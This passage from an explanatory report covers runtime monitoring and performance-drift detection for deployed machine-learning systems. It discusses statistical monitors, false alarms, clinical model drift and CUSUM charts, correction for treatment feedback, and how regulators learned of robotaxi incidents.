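The engineers store F for the training data before release. In service, the monitor collects recent inputs in a buffer until it has enough, and calculates F for this window. It then finds the largest gap between the two curves, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*:

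D = maxₓ |F_training(x) − F_window(x)|

If the gap is small, the system carries on. If it is large, the monitor calls for another system or a person to take over. The window then moves forward and the comparison repeats.

The window size limits how quickly this method can detect a change. With n independent inputs, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 1.36/√n in 95% of windows. That is 0.14 for 100 inputs and 0.035 for 1,500, the window size in one of the SafeML demonstrations. The drone's software processed up to 15 images per second, so it would need at least 100 seconds to fill the larger window. The method is therefore better suited to detecting gradual changes, such as thickening fog, than sudden ones, such as a child running into the road. Over weeks, it can also reveal drift.

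Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distance to estimate a model's accuracy without confirmed outcomes. They tested five types of classifier on an artificial dataset. For four of them, the estimate was within seven percentage points of the lowest accuracy in ten rounds of testing. For the fifth, the estimate was 77%, but the lowest accuracy was 51%, little better than guessing between two classes. Such an overestimate is dangerous because it would keep a failing model in use. The researchers call their results preliminary and note that some models remain accurate when their inputs shift, in which case the alarm would be unnecessary.

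### Conformal prediction and collision warnings

The methods so far produce a score but no promise about how often the model will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each prediction and guarantees how often the truth will fall inside it:

1. Set aside n examples with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Calculate the model's error on each, such as the difference between the predicted and the true distance to an obstacle.
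3. Choose a tolerable miss rate δ. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case is like the earlier examples, the range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 examples and δ = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at most q. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the range includes an unsafe value.

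This argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the set-aside examples and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Successive moments of a drive violate this assumption because each depends on the one before, and a change in conditions violates it too. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a rate of 90% could combine 95% on clear days with 50% in fog.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction does without exchangeability by correcting the margin as results arrive:

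δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the latest range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next margin, and a hit raises δₜ slightly. Over a long run, the miss rate approaches δ no matter how the data change.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to warn of collisions in simulation. At each step, a neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. The monitor calculates a predicted safety margin by subtracting the required clearance from the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle. After the five steps, it compares the prediction with what happened and stores the error. It raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than the (1 − δₜ) quantile of the stored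 errors. The researchers trained additional predictors on cases in which the original had been badly wrong.

The experiments simulated a small car in a narrow corridor and a race car in traffic. In the hardest tests, the small car lost five of its 21 laser beams, and the race car met up to five other vehicles after training with only one. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted. The monitor could warn of a violation at most five steps ahead.

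| Test and method | Recall | Precision | Average warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: prediction alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Corridor: with adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| Corridor: with margin and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Traffic: prediction alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Traffic: with adaptive margin | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| Traffic: with margin and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

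In the corridor, retraining accounted for most of the improvement. In traffic, the adaptive margin caught most of the violations that the plain prediction missed, but about 40% of its alarms were false even with retraining.

The guarantee is weaker over short periods. With the researchers' settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the miss rate over T steps can be as high as 0.1 + 21/T. That is about 20% over 200 steps, the longest corridor run, and 11% over 2,000. The guarantee also limits only the overall miss rate, so misses can cluster. In the simulations, safety dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners, where a warning matters most. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the monitor had the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, so their results do not cover a camera that fails to detect an obstacle.

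### Training a monitor on the model's own errors

Engineers can also damage inputs on purpose, observe when the model fails and train a second model to recognise those conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out seven steps and tried them on a network that reads speed-limit signs:

1. **List what could degrade the inputs, and write a formula for each.** They chose haze and blur. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength.
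2. **Apply every combination to a clean dataset.** Five levels of haze and five of blur turned 4,110 images into 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.
3. **Measure the model's accuracy on each dataset.** It was 98% on the clean images.
4. **Label each dataset with a safety level.** Accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving (15 datasets), 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed (7), and less than 40% meant handing over or stopping (3).
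5. **Divide the labelled images** into training and test sets.
6. **Train the monitor** to predict the safety level from the image alone.
7. **Test the monitor** on images held back from training.

The monitor chose the right level for 92% of the images. Always answering "normal driving" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets had that label. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers divided the images after making the damaged copies, so copies of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. The only damage tested was haze and blur, so the test did not measure how the monitor handles snow or graffiti on a sign.

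The monitor estimates how accurate the model usually is in such conditions. It does not predict whether the model has misread a given sign. At the "normal" level, the model could misread up to 30% of signs, though Vardal and colleagues present these thresholds only as an example. The advantage is that the labels come from the model's actual performance, so the monitor can learn to ignore damage that does little to reduce the model's accuracy.

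### Why most alarms can be false

Unsafe inputs are rare in a system that is good enough to release, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, which makes it hard to use. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of unsafe inputs but also flags 1% of safe ones. In a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unsafe inputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms would be true.

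At 15 images per second, the monitor would give a false alarm every seven seconds on average. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a monitor or turn it off. They suggest having it give a warning only after several high-risk inputs.

Requiring three alarms in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that each of a million situations lasts for at least three images, that 100 of the situations are unsafe, and that the monitor's errors in successive images are independent. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of safe images, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

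| Alarms required in a row | Unsafe situations caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Waiting for two further images adds nine missed situations and a delay of 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost two metres.

But errors in successive images are seldom independent. Low sun or a dirty lens affects one image as much as the next. If a false alarm in one image raises the chance of another in the next from 1% to 50%, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. That produces about 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of alarms are true. Misses are correlated too. A pedestrian whose coat blends into the background in one image will probably still blend in when the next is taken a fifteenth of a second later, so further images help less than the calculation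 suggests.

Combining different kinds of evidence usually helps more than repeating the same check. For example, a camera and a radar share fewer causes of error than two successive camera images. Their errors may still be correlated, so developers should measure the correlation on recordings from real use. A system can tolerate more false alarms if each one only slows it down briefly than if each one triggers an emergency stop.

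### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on runtime monitors measures how well they detect inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Very good results at detecting unusual inputs can therefore give a false impression of safety.

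Lin and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained a controller and then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training but still kept the pole safely upright, so an alarm for unusual inputs would have interrupted a working system.

Models also make many errors on familiar inputs. Sena Ferreira and colleagues noted in their 2024 survey that the best model on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had an accuracy of about 91%. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so a check for unusual images would not be expected to flag the roughly 9% that the model got wrong.

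Checks on inputs are still useful, even though the objection is right about how to score monitors. A safety case covers only the stated operating limits. Hodge and colleagues point out that outside those limits the system may well behave safely, but nobody can guarantee it. If an aircraft leaves its approved altitude, the evidence for its safety no longer applies, even if its next ten detections are correct. This justifies an alarm when the system leaves its operating limits. It is a weaker reason to reject every image that a statistical test flags as unusual, because the training data never cover everything within the limits.

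Developers should therefore score a monitor on whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones, the definition of a good monitor in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). Dario and colleagues use three measures for this:

- **Safety gain:** the proportion of dangerous cases that the monitor correctly rejects.
- **Residual hazard:** the proportion of dangerous cases that it lets through.
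- **Availability cost:** the proportion of safe cases that it wrongly rejects.

In the false-alarm example, these are 95 unsafe inputs caught, 5 missed and 9,999 safe inputs rejected. Accuracy alone would hide these errors, because the monitor classifies about 99% of all inputs correctly, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.99%.

For moving systems, the length of the warning also matters, because a correct alarm half a second before a collision may come too late to help. Some wrong outputs are harmless, and misjudging a parked car's colour matters less than overlooking a cyclist, so the final test is whether the monitor prevents dangerous behaviour by the whole system. Sena Ferreira and colleagues add that developers should test a monitor separately against every threat that their safety analysis identifies, such as unknown objects, bad weather, sensor faults and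 deliberate attacks. A monitor that performs well on average may still never detect one of these threats.

### What a monitor adds to a safety case

A runtime monitor supports a safety case because it can limit the harm from a failure, and its alarms can show that an assumption made before release no longer holds. A rising alarm rate across a fleet can therefore be an early warning. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for a detector at the start of development, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a stated rate of detection, because developers can't test a requirement as vague as "a robust detector". They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

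The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to defend. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that developers cannot reasonably justify one for advanced detectors of inputs outside a model's intended scope. Developers can measure how often such a detector flags normal inputs, since they have plenty of those. But they have no representative sample of situations nobody planned for, so a detection rate measured on one set of unusual images may not apply to another.

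Simple checks are easier to quantify. The paper's example is a model intended for use only in Germany. If half the uses outside its scope happen because the vehicle has left the country, and a location check catches 99% of these, the check detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope uses. The safety case can include that figure, although the estimate of one half also needs evidence. A provider can still run an advanced detector alongside the location check, but should not lower the estimated risk based on that detector's unproven performance.

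## Detecting gradual loss of accuracy

Runtime monitors check single outputs or a few minutes of data, but a model can lose accuracy over months while every input looks ordinary. Staff have to compare weeks of data with data from an earlier period to find such a decline, and then work out what changed. A different mix of patients, a renamed laboratory test and a failed database can all lower accuracy, and each needs a different response.

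### Causes of decline and their signals

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three kinds of shift, where X is a model's inputs and Y is the outcome it predicts. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Label shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with that outcome look the same as before. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so the same inputs now go with a different outcome. Changes in equipment, coding or data delivery can look like any of these, even if the patients or traffic have not changed.

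| Cause | Example | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | A model trained on older patients serves younger ones; a taxi service expands to a city with more cyclists | Many related inputs move together; accuracy holds among comparable cases |
| Outcome more or less common | Influenza season; more pedestrians crossing near a new school | Alarms and confirmed cases rise together; the share of cases caught holds, but the share of alarms that are true changes |
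| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | A new treatment guideline; drivers who stop giving way at a junction | Inputs and outputs look normal, but confirmed outcomes no longer match the predictions |
| Changed equipment or coding | A new scanner; a new code for a blood test | One input, or one site, changes from a particular date |
| Broken data feed | A database that is offline overnight | Missing or old values; the number of predictions drops |

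Staff can check the last two causes within hours by comparing the date of the change with records of new equipment and software updates. Concept drift is the hardest to detect because only confirmed outcomes reveal it.

Dolin and colleagues recommend one statistical test for a change in the data and another for a fall in performance larger than a tolerable amount. The second test is necessary because many changes in the data are harmless, and with enough patients almost any difference is statistically significant.

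### Two years of monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Control Tower is a model that predicts which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the data science team monitored the model for two years.

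Four people took monthly turns checking a web page every Monday and Thursday, which usually took five to ten minutes. The page compared the last two weeks of risk scores and inputs with the training data and showed missing values and the number of predictions per day. It also ranked the inputs by their importance to the model, so staff could deal first with the changes most likely to matter. A longer history marked an input in red if its drift was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance alone.

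Faust lists 14 dated problems from August 2019 to May 2023. Thirteen were technical faults, such as server reboots, an expired certificate and a database that stopped responding during its nightly update. The list is a sample from emails between the data scientists and IT staff, so it probably overstates the share of IT faults.

The remaining problem arose when the hospital adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The code was absent from the training data, and the model did not count tests recorded under it. The number of troponin tests therefore seemed to fall gradually, which looked like a change in patients. The team linked the new code to the old input. Retraining the model would have been the wrong response, and Faust advises teams to rule out faults in the data supply before considering it.

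The team never measured accuracy. It had planned to collect data on which patients went on to receive palliative care, but other work took priority. The risk scores stayed nearly constant for two years, with a trend that was statistically significant but too small to matter. Stable scores are some evidence that the data supply was sound, but they would look the same if doctors had changed their minds about who needs palliative care.

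IT staff normally fixed a fault on the same day, but fixes took up to a week when the hospital furloughed some of them during the pandemic. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department has since automated more of this work. It has put 17 algorithms into clinical use since 2019, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily, weekly and annual checks on them, with automatic alerts.

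### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

A change in patients can greatly affect a model that nobody has altered, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic health record system, warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

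In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of sepsis alerts in four health systems during the week that began three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the number during the week that began three weeks after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
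| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The drop in patient numbers therefore explains less than half of the rise from 9% to 21% in the share of patients with alerts. The other 410 alerts a day were due to sicker patients, false alarms or both.

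Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. COVID-19 can cause the same fever and fast breathing as bacterial sepsis, so a correct warning of severe illness may still prompt the wrong treatment. The alert count was still useful because both true and false alerts take up nurses' limited time. A hospital can count alerts each day without confirmed outcomes, and one that had set a limit on the count would not have had to wait for nurses to complain.

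### Accuracy, subgroups and calibration

Once outcomes are known, staff can calculate accuracy for each week or month and compare it with accuracy before release. Doctors usually call recall (the share of true cases caught) *sensitivity*, and precision (the share of alarms that are true) *positive predictive value*. Staff should calculate both measures separately for each site, type of scanner and important group of patients.

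The two measures can move separately, as they did in a risk score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs calculates for more than five million people. The score estimates a veteran's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which the researchers estimate added 18,288 false positives. They found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018, so checks in those years would have given no warning of the later fall.

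Kolla and colleagues link the decline in positive predictive value to 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted, including hospital stays, telehealth use and blood pressure. But retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline, and their own figures suggest that the value fell simply because fewer veterans died or entered hospital. The share who did so fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the score flagged 10% of veterans and caught about 48% of the outcomes in both years. At the lower rate, the positive predictive value is 0.48 × 2.97 / 10, or 14.3%. The model ranked veterans about as well as before, so a hospital that looked only at the predictive value might have replaced it unnecessarily.

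*Calibration* is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Analysts often summarise it by fitting a line to the log-odds, where p is the predicted risk:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds(p)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the outcome 11% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 80% have it 73% of the time. If the hospital treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk, it will treat the wrong number of people.

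Calibration can fail while the model still ranks patients correctly. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them. Each cell below gives the value before release, in the first six months and afterwards.

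| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk estimate from CT and MR images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the first two models, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while any change in the AUROC was still within the margin of error. A team that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem later. The imaging model had a larger early fall in AUROC than the others.

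Calibration also declined most when more inputs were missing or data arrived late, and the decline had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute-care models, the missing or late data were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Such gaps can be measured immediately, so they provide early warning with little effort. The study covered only four models, with about two dozen monthly measurements of each, so it cannot show that missing or late data caused the decline.

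### Cumulative-sum charts

Judging each month separately ignores evidence, because several slightly bad months in a row may be more significant than one very bad month. A *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart* keeps a running total that rises with bad results and falls with good ones. Factories have long used these charts to control quality.

Take the chest-scan tool from the earlier example, which should miss no more than 10% of cancers. The hospital wants to know quickly if the miss rate doubles to 20%. After each confirmed cancer, staff update the total S:

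Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The weight w is ln(p₁/p₀) after a miss and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a catch, where p₀ is the acceptable miss rate and p₁ the unacceptable one. With rates of 10% and 20%, a miss adds 0.69 and a catch subtracts 0.12. The ratio is about six to one, so staff can add 6 points for a miss and subtract 1 for a catch. Ten cancers then change the total by an average of −3 at the acceptable rate and +4 at the doubled rate. The total cannot go below zero, so a long good period does not delay the alarm when performance later declines.

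The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The table shows the average results for this example, with 20 cancers a week.

| Threshold (points) | Time between false alarms at a 10% miss rate | Delay in detecting a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 184 cancers (9 weeks) | 32 cancers (1.6 weeks) |
| 24 | 429 cancers (21 weeks) | 46 cancers (2.3 weeks) |
| 30 | 923 cancers (46 weeks) | 61 cancers (3.0 weeks) |
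| 36 | 1,903 cancers (95 weeks) | 75 cancers (3.8 weeks) |

Raising the threshold by six points roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays detection by about 15 more cancers. A threshold of 30 would give about one false alarm a year, which most radiology departments could tolerate. At that threshold, a hospital that sees one cancer a week would need more than a year to detect the change.

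*AIM-CU*, a tool presented by FDA research fellow Prathapan, does this kind of calculation. The user enters an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool returns the chart settings and the expected delay.

A CUSUM can also track a model's outputs while outcomes are still missing. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this on two commercial chest X-ray products, using stored images from two British hospital trusts. For each type of finding, they first estimated the probability p that the product would report it, given the patient's age and sex. One chart was set to detect a doubling of the odds of a report, and a second to detect a halving. On the first chart, a positive report added ln(2/(1 + p)) and a negative one subtracted ln(1 + p). A positive report therefore added more when it was less expected, with 0.64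 added if p was 5% and 0.36 if p was 40%.

The team simulated 5,000 sequences of normal results for each chart and set the threshold so that about 5% of them gave a false alarm. Across 898 X-rays at one trust, the charts signalled a change in three findings for one product and one finding for the other. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that these signals may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for the number. If each product had 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms. Even a real signal would show only that the product was reporting a finding more or less often, which would be correct if the mix of patients had changed.

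At the other trust, the team could not analyse the inputs or outputs because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late. Hospitals need to keep such data long enough to notice a problem and investigate it.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of true cases it needs is approximately:

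n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.645 for the 5% one-sided test and z₂ = 0.842 for the 80% power. The result is (0.494 + 0.337)² / 0.1², or about 69 true cases.

Only people who have the condition count towards the 69, so if 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 3,450 patients. At 100 patients a day, that takes 35 days, plus the wait for outcomes, which for sepsis was 3 to 14 days in Kopanitsa's study.

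Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires 253 cases, or 127 days at the same hospital. Detecting the original ten-point fall in a group that makes up 5% of patients would take 690 days, if the condition is equally common in that group. Hospitals therefore often have to combine their data to get separate results for small groups.

Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes more cases when the model's sensitivity is lower to begin with. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports sepsis in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays and a model sensitivity of 62%. Detecting a fall to 52% would require 149 sepsis cases, or about 4,500 stays.

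The formula assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly and can find every case, including those the model missed. Finding the missed cases is difficult when nobody checks the negative results. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software reports as normal without a radiologist. This takes a lot of radiologists' time when misses are rare. In the chest-scan example, the tool leaves 1,840 scans a week unmarked and misses about two cancers, so a radiologist would have to read about 920 unmarked scans, on average, to find one.

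Staff can reduce the work of confirming outcomes by choosing which cases to check. The method in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates the model's performance and uses the uncertainty of that estimate to choose which cases need a confirmed outcome. Cases chosen this way may not represent all patients, so analysts have to account for how the cases were chosen.

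### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

When outcomes take months to learn, a hospital can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 60%, and gives the other 900 an average risk of 2%. If these risks are right, 60 flagged patients and 18 unflagged ones will develop sepsis. The hospital can then estimate the model's sensitivity as 60/78, or 77%, on the same day.

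Suppose a new infection doubles the true risk among the unflagged patients to 4% without changing any of the model's inputs. The model will miss 36 cases, and its true sensitivity will be 60/96, or 62.5%. The estimate will still be 77%, because it is calculated from the model's predicted risks, which are now wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about concept drift in general. Confidence-based estimates can follow slow, smooth changes but not abrupt ones, and staff need occasional confirmed outcomes to check the calibration.

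Other methods use confidence less directly. *Average threshold confidence* sets a confidence cutoff so that the share of earlier cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. The share of new cases above that cutoff is then the estimate of current accuracy. *Difference of confidence* estimates the loss of accuracy from the gap between average confidence on old and new data. A model's confidence may be too high for one class and too low for another, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates each class separately, which also makes it possible to estimate sensitivity and precision. Combining several confidence scores gave the most accurate estimates.

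*Importance weighting* estimates a model's current accuracy from old cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to those that resemble current patients. If a model is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older ones, its accuracy is 90.5% when 30% of patients are older. If that share rises to 50%, the estimate falls to 87.5%. The method works only if accuracy within each age group is unchanged and the old data contain enough patients like the current ones.

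Both assumptions fail if a broken feed records every missing age as zero, because the data would then be weighted as if many infants had suddenly arrived. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research on these estimates has mostly assumed that the source of the change is known, although population changes and data faults can occur together. Staff should rule out faults in the data feed before they trust such an estimate. If the estimate falls, they have good reason to collect outcomes sooner. A steady estimate is only weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

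### When a warning prevents the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead if people act on the model's warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without the model. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of the 80.

| | Without treatment from the warnings | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
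| Sepsis among unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 27% |

The model has prevented 40 cases, but the records make it look much less accurate than it is. This distortion grows as the treatment becomes more effective. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated made the recorded sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value, and the positive predictive value about 65% lower. A hospital that trusted those figures could withdraw a useful model or retrain it on misleading outcomes.

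**Withholding outputs.** The hospital can hide the warnings for randomly chosen patients and score the model on them. This gives the most trustworthy result, but it is slow, and those patients lose any benefit from the warnings. If the hospital in the sample-size example withheld warnings from 10 of its 100 daily patients, it would need 345 days to collect 69 cases. A model that still performed as specified would flag about 62 of them. Withholding is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues note that the ethical objection grows as clinicians come to rely on the model and its use becomes standard care.

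**Using surrogate outcomes.** A hospital can track results such as deaths from sepsis instead of scoring the model's predictions. This does not require withholding warnings from any patient, but the results are hard to interpret. If deaths do not fall, the model may be inaccurate, staff may be ignoring it or the treatment may not work. If deaths fall, the cause may be the season or another change in care. Another kind of surrogate is an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. This shortens the wait but does not remove the feedback problem, because treatment can change the earlier outcome too.

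Adding treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk. *Prediction under intervention* avoids this by estimating what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, developers should ideally train such models on randomised trials, though they can use ordinary records if they adjust for why some patients received treatment. A hospital that has bought an existing model can rarely retrain it in either way.

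Ansari and colleagues instead correct the recorded results. They first estimate C, the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the model has caused:

C = (effect of treatment × share treated) after release − (effect of treatment × share treated) before release

Suppose treatment lowers the risk of those who receive it by 50 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 5% to 13%. Then C is −0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.05, or −0.04, which matches the 40 prevented cases in 1,000. The corrected figures are:

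sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who were unflagged and had the outcome) / (recorded outcome rate − C)

positive predictive value = recorded value − C / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/(0.06 + 0.04), or 80%, and the positive predictive value is 0.27 + 0.04/0.15, or 53%. Both match the true values.

The correction does not harm patients, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by only 30 points, it would calculate a sensitivity of 76% and a positive predictive value of 43%. Estimating the effect from hospital records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the records include all of it. Ansari and colleagues have tested the correction only in simulations that met its assumptions.

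The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a model that makes one prediction per patient and influences staff only through alerts. Many sepsis models update their scores throughout a stay, and nurses may see a rising score before any alert, so the method does not yet suit these models, even though sepsis prediction is one of the uses where it is most needed.

The rate of sepsis among unflagged patients needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. Treatment that follows an alert cannot change what happens to these patients, so the rate is the same in both columns of the table. Hospitals can track it with little effort. A rise means that the model is missing more cases, sepsis has become more common, or care of unflagged patients has changed.

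Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will not survive and doctors therefore withhold intensive care, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends evaluating a model's effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as its accuracy.

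## Collecting and ranking reports of incidents

Indicators detect only what their designers thought to measure. Many other faults are first discovered through a single event, such as a nurse's complaint or a crash. Someone then has to collect reports of these events, work out which ones describe the same fault, and decide what to deal with first. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems common to all kinds of monitoring, and practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on tracking incidents.

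### Where incidents come to light

| Source | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event detection | Waymo's field monitoring picked up a school-bus event in September 2025 | Events the software misperceives; events for which no engineer wrote a trigger |
| Staff and user complaints | Michigan nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts | Errors that look like normal outputs; faults that people work around |
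| Outside observers | Austin's school district recorded taxis passing its buses | Events in places where nobody is watching; causes inside the software |
| News reports | A taxi drove around a school bus in Atlanta | Undramatic events; events in private places such as hospitals |
| Regulators' databases | A taxi struck a child in Santa Monica | Events below the reporting threshold; how often people use the system |

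Automatic detection is the fastest source of incident reports and can cover every vehicle or patient, but it often depends on the same perception system that failed. Complaints avoid this problem, but people must make the effort to file them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical case of emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless. They may ignore it without reporting it, and because uselessness is not normally a reportable fault, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator would find out.

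Outside observers are most valuable when a system gets in people's way without hitting anything. A fire crew knows at once that a self-driving taxi is blocking its engine, but a crash report will record the delay only if there is also a collision. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

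### How NHTSA learned of two robotaxi problems

NHTSA learned from the news about a fault in how Waymo's taxis respond to school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped on a side street beside a bus that was letting students off. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October, 25 days later.

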